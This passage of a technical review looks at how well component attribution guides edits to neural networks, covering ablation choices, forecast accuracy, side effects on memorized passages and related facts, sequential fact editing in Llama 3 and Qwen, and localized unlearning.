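Suppose the target is to lower the margin by 1 point. A set that lowers it by 1 on every prompt has no loss. A set that lowers it by 3 on half the prompts and raises it by 1 on the other half has the same average effect, but misses the target by 2 on every prompt. The formula with interactions chose sets whose average effects were closer to the target, but those effects varied more between prompts, which cancelled the gain.

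Better predictions of the average would not have helped much. Erramilli calculated which sets an editor would choose if they knew every set's exact average effect on the test prompts. The editor's choices would match the best set in only 3 of the 30 cases and have a loss of 0.927, compared with 0.749 for the best possible choices.

Erramilli then tried to predict the loss itself, using the same measurements and the same kind of formula, with added terms for pairs of heads. The formula was fitted to each set's average distance from the target instead of its average effect. In the first trial, this lowered the loss by 22.6%, from 1.076 to 0.833. But every option in that trial required ablating at least four heads, and ablating none would have given a lower loss of 0.750. The intact model had also failed a preset accuracy check on the prompts.

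The second trial used prompts that the model handled well, added the option of doing nothing, and set the target at 1 point. Choosing by predicted loss gave a loss of 0.891, which was 18.5% lower than the 1.093 from choosing by predicted average effect. Doing nothing had a loss of 1, so choosing by predicted average effect was worse than leaving the model alone.

Erramilli chose the 1-point target because the first trial suggested the method would do well there. In a later comparison, predicting the loss still beat predicting the average at 0.5 and 1.5 points. At 0.5 points, however, the edits chosen by predicting the loss had a 46% higher loss than making no edit, so a method can rank edits well even when none of them is worth making.

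### The same test on a larger model

The second task uses Qwen2.5-7B and prompts that list three pairs, such as letters with colours, and then repeat one letter. The output is how much higher the model scores the matching colour than the other two. Erramilli found eight heads that contribute to this difference and measured the output for all 256 combinations of them, fitting formulas to half the combinations and testing on the rest. An additive formula had an average error of 0.121, and one that added terms for pairs of heads had an error of 0.040.

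Predicting the loss again led to better choices than predicting the average effect, with a loss of 0.870 instead of 0.955 (8.9% lower). Doing nothing gave a loss of 1.727. The two methods did not clearly differ on the largest of the three targets. All the choices in this task used formulas with pair terms, so the task doesn't show whether the large gain in accuracy from those terms would have improved the choices.

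Both tasks cover a few hand-picked heads and a narrow range of prompts, and edits don't usually aim for an exact target. The closest parallel in ordinary editing is the reference set, where the margin should not change on any example. An edit that raises the margin by 3 on half the reference examples and lowers it by 3 on the other half leaves the average unchanged. These changes would still count under Shah and colleagues' definition of an effective edit, which averages the sizes of the changes regardless of direction. But part of their evidence that the pen edit spared other pictures is that average margins stayed the same, which could hide such changes.

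Unlike the formulas that Erramilli fitted to averages, COAR has separate scores for each example, so an editor could forecast the change on every example and then calculate the expected loss of a whole set. COAR-Edit uses a simpler method that favours components whose scores vary little between examples. This usually helps, but it ignores whether the variations of different components cancel out or reinforce one another.

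### Small steps and large ones

Forecasts can also be accurate for small changes but fail for the larger ones an editor wants. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, using four language models and tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that find features in a model's activations.

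Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs. Guo and colleagues compared this method with a gradient-based attribution, calculated as in attribution patching. To test both, they added a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the prompt and measured the effect on the answer.

For small steps of a quarter of the normal variation along the feature's direction, the attribution was almost exactly right for all 380 combinations of feature and task. Predictions based on how the output varied along that direction across ordinary prompts were typically 130 to 400 times too large. However, the small steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, far too little for a useful edit.

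Guo and colleagues then used steps of one and five times the feature's highest activation on the test prompts. The table shows how often the attribution was wrong by more than half its own size, and how often the first token of the answer changed. One group of features came from a statistical test of importance, and the other had the steepest slopes between feature and output. The ranges cover the four models.

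| Step | Features | Attribution wrong by more than half | First token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | Importance test | 4% to 24% | 5% to 22% |
| Highest activation | Steepest slopes | 7% to 15% | 2% to 7% |
| Five times that | Importance test | 65% to 74% | 30% to 68% |
| Five times that | Steepest slopes | 39% to 60% | 15% to 34% |

The attribution failed most often at the step size that changed answers most often. COAR avoids this particular problem because it doesn't use gradients. Gradient-based forecasts still did fairly well for ablations of single features, which change the activations less at each position than the largest steps do. When an ablation had any effect, they got the direction of the effect right 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from ordinary prompts.

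Better predictions also led to better choices. Guo and colleagues took the features that had passed the importance test and checked which one had the largest real effect at a step of one highest activation. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the attribution ranked that feature first 16 times, the importance test three times, and the slope once. This is the best evidence for choosing by predicted effect, although the attribution missed the strongest feature in 12 cases and its advantage shrank at larger steps. The comparison also covers only the size of a feature's effect on the answer, not its other effects.

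### What different kinds of evidence support

Guo and colleagues prove a general result that explains why predictions from ordinary prompts fail. Suppose a model's activations vary in some directions on natural prompts but never in another. Two models could give the same outputs on all those prompts but respond quite differently when their activations are changed in the unused direction. No score computed from the activations and outputs on those prompts could distinguish the two models. COAR's undetermined constant is a small example of the same problem, because runs that always ablate 1,136 filters can't show what happens when that number changes.

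Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort out which claims each kind of evidence supports. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: some activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read off from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new kinds of attack |
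| Counterfactual: on one prompt, a particular change would have led to refusal | A claim about that prompt | A claim about other prompts, without a model of how the parts depend on one another |

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

COAR's records come from interventions, so they support claims about the average effects of similar ablations. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely impossible to verify without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for plain ablations, because anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with a component switched off. Questions about concepts are harder, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised a request as dangerous. To answer that, a researcher has to decide which activations represent the concept and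 which to hold fixed.

Joshi and colleagues add that a set of components can be sufficient to control a behaviour without being necessary for it. A sufficient set is enough for correcting a mistake, but permanently removing knowledge requires evidence that the model can't access it in some other way.

They suggest that editing knowledge requires more exact evidence than steering. For steering, finding a group of directions that together contain a concept may be enough, even if the evidence can't separate them. But to change one fact without changing related ones, an editor has to separate the individual elements.

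### Nominating components and testing the edit

An editor can run the edited model to see what the edit does, so they don't have to trust a forecast. On this view, attribution is only needed to find candidate components, and the test results justify the edit. Shah and colleagues partly took this approach when they used a validation set to choose how many components to ablate for the group edits, and Jin and colleagues tested every component they had selected by score.

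Testing the edited models on new examples removes most of the problems with correlation. Scale and offset no longer matter, and the test exposes filters that ranked highly by luck. Attribution makes the search much shorter. There are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose eight filters from ResNet-50, but with a ranking, an editor can test the top filter, then the top two, and so on up to 50, using only 50 edited models. A correlation of 0.65 may be plenty for narrowing the search in this way.

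But if this is all attribution does, a ranking that takes less compute might do just as well. COAR needs 6 million runs to make ResNet-50 forget one class, enough to test 6,000 candidate edits on 1,000 pictures each. Whether COAR justifies the extra compute depends on how good its candidate edits are compared with those from a less compute-intensive method followed by more testing, and a correlation doesn't measure that.

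Testing can rule out bad candidates for ablation, but it can't identify components that the attribution missed. A backup filter with a score near zero won't be among the top 50, so none of the 50 edited models will show the effect of ablating it too.

Testing many edits on the same examples also brings back selection error. If 50 edits are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking edit will appear about 2.2 points better than it is. The editor therefore needs fresh examples for the final check and, as Erramilli's results show, should include the unedited model among the options.

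Even a final check with no failures covers only inputs like those tested. An edited model that passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests could still fail on about one input in a thousand. The tests put no limit on the failure rate for other kinds of input, such as prompts written to bring back a removed behaviour. COAR can't provide that limit either, because it makes no predictions for examples that nobody has scored.

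Joshi and colleagues make a similar point against researchers who would judge interpretability only by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. They argue that success on such a task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the task but fail elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when a user rephrases the question. Causal inference researchers have worked out conditions under which an effect measured in one setting carries over to another. Joshi and colleagues propose applying these conditions to model editing, but they leave open whether this could predict which prompts an edit will work on before anyone makes it.

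## What edits damage and how it is measured

An edit can do harm outside its target because the editor changed the wrong components, or changed the right ones too crudely, such as by deleting a filter that needed only a small adjustment. The editor may also have failed to specify everything that had to change with the target or stay the same. Of these causes, only changing the wrong components counts against attribution as a guide to editing.

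### Components with several functions

An attribution computed on pictures of fences estimates what each filter contributes to recognizing fences. If a filter also helps the model recognize tennis nets, ablating it will make the model worse at recognizing them, even if the filter's score for fences is exactly right.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, measured this kind of harm on passages that language models had memorized, such as licence texts, famous quotations and addresses. They gave a model the start of a passage and counted how many of the remaining tokens it predicted correctly. They then ranked the neurons by their importance for that one passage, set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero, and tested the model on the target passage and all the others. These are the average results for Pythia-6.9B when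 they ablated 0.5% of the neurons in each layer except the lowest:

| Method of choosing neurons | Target passage, change in points | Other memorized passages, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Size of activations | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming learn which neurons a passage depends on by masking many at once. They erased the target passage best but did the most damage to other passages. They erased a little over half of the target, while the average loss of 14.7 points across the 499 other passages is equivalent to forgetting 73 of them completely.

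In GPT-2 XL, the damage tended to fall on related passages. Ablating the neurons identified for one address also impaired recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggested that the methods might not find the neurons specific to each passage, or that the model might use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them.

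Later research makes shared neurons look more likely. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews evidence that word-for-word memory of a paragraph is spread over many triggers and depends on a model's general language abilities. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a cleaner test, in which the experimenters chose where memorized text would be stored. During training, repeated passages could change only one group of MLP neurons, and other text could change only the rest. Removing the first group still harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text, and the harm grew as training went on. Because the experimenters had set the location, an attribution error can't explain the harm. The rest of the model had probably come to rely on those neurons. Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off their reserved components during part of training.

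### What an average hides

The median COAR-Edit correction of a single picture could make the model misclassify up to 100 more of ImageNet's validation pictures, which include 50 from each of 1,000 classes. Those errors might be spread over 100 classes, one picture in each, which few users would notice. They might also include every picture in two classes, leaving the model unable to recognize two kinds of object. Overall accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases, and it might not fall at all if other classes improve.

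Counting the losses in each class easily distinguishes these cases. If 100 losses fell at random among the 1,000 classes, the chance of any class losing four or more pictures would be about 0.4%. Small losses are harder to detect, because a fall of 4 percentage points in one class's accuracy is only two pictures. Shah and colleagues looked for falls in other classes after making a model forget fences, but when they corrected a model's errors on single pictures, they summarised the effects by overall accuracy.

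Some important groups of examples are not classes. If a group makes up 1% of a test set, the model's accuracy on it can fall from 85% to 35% while overall accuracy falls by only half a point. Testing each group separately would reveal the drop, but only for groups that someone has labeled.

Testing on data from a different source can reveal harm that no breakdown of the original test set would show. A filter might do almost nothing on ordinary photographs but be essential for recognizing sketches. Shah and colleagues used sketches to check that their fence edit still worked, and the same sketches can show whether the model still recognizes the other 999 classes.

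Broad exams hide damage to language models in a similar way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, changed 10,000 facts in Qwen3-8B, one after another. Between the 1,000th edit and the 10,000th, its MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%, but the share of unrelated factual prompts on which its top answer matched the original fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, a loss of more than a fifth. Scores on this second test are low even without damage. Two methods that leave Llama 3's weights unchanged scored 21.6%, so unedited Llama 3 probably scores about the same.

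### Choosing the reference set

The reference set determines which kinds of damage an editor can avoid. Shah and colleagues used 50 random ImageNet pictures as references for the pen edit. Those pictures cover at most 50 of the 1,000 classes, so any particular class has only about a 5% chance of being included. If a filter matters only for tennis nets, its scores on the references will usually be close to zero, and the editor won't be able to tell from the ranking that ablating it would do damage.

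The side effects of the pen edit fell mainly on pictures of similar objects, so a better reference set would include many such pictures, along with rare groups that the editor especially wants to protect. Covering everything would take too much computation, since ten reference pictures for every ImageNet class would require a billion runs of the model, at 100,000 per picture.

The way COAR-Edit uses its references can also make damage worse. Suppose an editor wants to raise the output on the targets, and two filters both have an average score of −0.4 there. On the references, the first filter averages 0 and the second averages 0.3, so ablating the second should lower the reference output by 0.3. COAR-Edit would still ablate the second filter first, because τ measures the difference between the two groups. With the group sizes and spreads from the earlier example, τ is −9.2 for the second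 filter and −5.3 for the first. The attribution scores correctly show the expected harm, so the fault is in how COAR-Edit selects filters. A selection rule that also required average reference scores close to zero would avoid this problem.

Methods that write new weights also need something like a reference set. Liu and colleagues express several of them, including MEMIT, as choosing the change Δ to a weight matrix W that minimises

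λ₁‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖ΔK₀‖².

The columns of K are the inputs for the facts to change, and the columns of V are the desired outputs. K₀ contains inputs from a sample of ordinary text, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between making the edit and preserving the old outputs. The second term is a total over the sample, so it protects common inputs best. An edit can greatly change the output for a rare input while adding little to this total.

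### Related facts

Changing one fact often means that others should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, but its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

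Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests both kinds of fact. It counts only edits that succeeded on the fact itself, and only questions whose original answer the model knew. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL after editing with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. MEND trains a separate network to produce the weight changes.

| Question | Should the answer change? | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
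| Another fact about Prince, such as his mother | No | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| A fact that follows logically, such as the new sibling's sibling | Yes | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The profession of Prince's sibling | Yes | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| The siblings of the founder of Prince's record label | Yes | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

The first row is the most worrying, because after a successful edit the model lost more than 60% of the other facts it could previously recall about the same subject. Larger models did better on average, but the problem remained. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from a LLaMA model edited with ROME. Only 20.5% repeated the old answer. In 45% the model declined to answer, and in 34.5% it gave a wrong object or unrelated text.

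ROME's design helps explain why it damages other facts about the subject. The vector k that identifies the subject contains little information about the question being asked, so questions about Prince's mother can trigger the same change as questions about his siblings. Liu and colleagues still list this focus on subjects as an open problem for current methods, especially when several edits concern the same subject.

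This suggests that the edit was crude, and a comparison with prompting supports that explanation. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With edits to popular subjects, LLaMA kept 78.0% of its other facts about the subject this way, compared with 20.6% after ROME. On facts that follow logically from the new one, it scored 57.2%, compared with 22.0%. The model could therefore handle many of the consequences when it received the new fact in another form. But prompting involves no choice of location, so the comparison does not rule out that a weight edit elsewhere would also have done better.

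These comparisons are not perfectly fair, because each method is scored only on its own successful edits. A method that fails on most difficult edits can therefore get a good score on the easy ones that remain. When Park and Jo used RippleEdits on diffusion and ordinary language models in 2026, between 18 and 99 out of 100 edits passed the initial check, depending on the model and method.

When a related fact should have changed but didn't, the edit's specification often left out the consequences of the new fact. *ChainEdit* (2025) addresses this by using logical rules to work out which other facts to edit. However, an edit can also affect facts that have no logical connection to it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations. An editor may therefore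 need to protect facts that people wouldn't think of as related.

Unlearning has the same problem. In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for overlooking how facts are connected. They use "superficial unlearning" for both leaving connected knowledge in place when it should go and erasing irrelevant knowledge. Testing only the target question would detect neither.

Suppose an editor removes the fact that Anna lives in Lyon from a model, but the model can still state that she works at a certain bakery and that the bakery is in Lyon. A user can recover her city by combining those two facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats such facts as links in a network, weighted by the model's confidence in them. It searches for paths from the subject to the forgotten answer, then finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path. Unlearning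 those supporting facts produced much deeper forgetting than unlearning the target alone, while largely preserving the model's usefulness. But if one of those facts is the bakery's location, removing it makes the model less useful to anyone who wants to find the bakery. The editor has to decide whether hiding Anna's city matters more than keeping the bakery's location, and attribution can't determine that.

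### Many edits in a row

Damage also builds up when an editor makes many changes. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed by about 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3. The edited models had lost most of the new facts and much of their general language ability. Editing 10,000 facts jointly in one batch still worked.

The main experiments used the same layers for every version of each method, so the differences came from how the editor calculated the changes. The simplest approach calculates each edit without regard to earlier ones. A second, which AlphaEdit normally uses, is also designed to preserve earlier edits. Liu and colleagues propose a batch-equivalent method, which keeps running totals so that the weights after each new fact match those from a single joint edit of all the facts so far.

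They prove upper limits on how far the weights can drift. With the simplest approach, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. When the editor protects earlier edits, it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. With the batch-equivalent method, it doesn't grow. In their example, a layer has one weight, and every edit involves the same input and a correction of the same size, r. 10,000 edits move the weight by 5,000r with the simplest approach, by about 9r with protection for earlier edits, and by about r with the batch-equivalent method.

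The table compares the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT with three other methods on Llama 3. PMET refines MEMIT for single or joint edits, while SimIE and HSE are designed for long sequences of edits.

| Method | New facts right after 300 edits | New facts right after 6,000 | Unrelated prompts unchanged after 300 | Unrelated prompts unchanged after 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 79.7% | 0% | 20.4% | 0% |
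| SimIE | 98.8% | 0% | 20.1% | 0% |
| HSE | 99.3% | 64.6% | 20.9% | 4.1% |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 99.3% | 96.4% | 21.0% | 21.5% |

Other remedies helped less. Filtering or shrinking each weight change postponed the collapse by only a few hundred edits. After 10,000 edits, GRACE, which stores edits outside the model's weights, got every new fact right and scored 21.6% on unrelated prompts, but its edits carried over to only 13.8% of rewordings. A batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 71.4% on rewordings and 20.8% on unrelated prompts.

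Even rounding affected accuracy on Qwen3-8B. Two ways of computing the batch-equivalent edit are identical in exact arithmetic, but after 10,000 edits, accuracy on the new facts was 91.3% with one and 81.2% with the other. This kind of damage comes from a crude edit and is not evidence against the location. The guarantee covers only edits to one layer, or to several layers whose changes the editor calculates independently, so it doesn't extend to MEMIT's standard way of coordinating layers.

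Repeated ablation edits can't make weights grow, but they remove more and more of the network. If 1,000 corrections each removed three filters from a ResNet-50, with no overlap, 13% of its filters would be gone, close to the 15% at which Shah and colleagues saw accuracy fall significantly. Many corrections would probably share filters, so the actual total would be lower.

### Maps that go out of date

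An attribution describes a model at one moment. If an editor then trains the chosen components, the model changes, and other components may become important. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this during the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama 3. They repeatedly searched for each task's circuit, the small set of connected components that does most of the work, and measured how far it had moved:

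circuit distance = the sum over all connections of |effect before − effect after|.

Circuits changed even for tasks the model had started out performing with perfect accuracy. Attention components changed much more than MLP components. The MLP components changed only about half as much for factual tasks as for skills such as reversing a list.

Chen and colleagues tested whether an initial map of components stays useful during training. They compared fine-tuning the whole model, only the 800 components the map located, and 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. The aim was to improve the model at a task such as arithmetic without harming its answers to OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Training the located components worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training random ones. The researchers conclude that the initial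 map left out components that became important later, and that freezing those components hindered learning.

The arithmetic experiment, however, is weak evidence about damage. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was between 24% and 27% for both located and random components, regardless of how many were trained. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and there was little knowledge left that a better choice of components could have preserved.

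A follow-up experiment gives better support for the idea of an outdated map. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the result, and then trained only those components in the original model. This gave substantially better results on both arithmetic and the science questions. It isn't a practical way to choose where to edit, because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first.

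If their explanation is right, the damage comes from changing the wrong location. That counts against using attribution to guide training, even when the scores were accurate for the original model. The problem is smaller for a single ablation edit, because no training follows the attribution, but it returns if developers later fine-tune the model and reuse the old scores.

### Does attribution reduce the damage?

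For ablation edits, attribution clearly beats chance at finding components that matter. In the experiments on memorized passages, ablating random neurons had almost no effect, while ablating the highest-ranked neurons harmed the target passage several times as much as other passages. But better erasure came with more damage, so a method that finds more influential neurons doesn't necessarily give a cleaner edit.

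The evidence is more mixed when the edit involves training. Chen and colleagues compared the same three choices of components on two unlearning tasks. One task was to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, and the other was to remove induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Forgetting is the percentage of target questions the model got wrong, and retained accuracy is its score on OpenBookQA.

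| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Located | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Located | 95.5% | 36.7% |

On biology, training only the located components did better on both measures than training random ones. Compared with training the whole model, it caused more forgetting but slightly lower retained accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that localization reduced the damage. On induction, restricting the training improved both measures, but restricting it to random components gave nearly all of the benefit. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by the stability of MLP components, which matter more for factual knowledge than for skills.

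Earlier results are divided in the same way. Ko and colleagues did far less damage by training the layers with the highest tracing effects than by training random layers. But Lee and colleagues planted knowledge in chosen weights and found no advantage in unlearning it there. Much of the protection that researchers have credited to localization may come from changing fewer weights, so comparing a localized edit only with unrestricted training can't show that the location was a good one.

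Some newer methods try to limit damage when choosing where to edit. WAGLE scores each weight using both the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep, and CLUE separates components that serve only one of these from those that serve both. Chen and colleagues compared both with other methods on arithmetic, but retained accuracy was between 22% and 26% for every method, too close to guessing to show whether WAGLE or CLUE limits damage.
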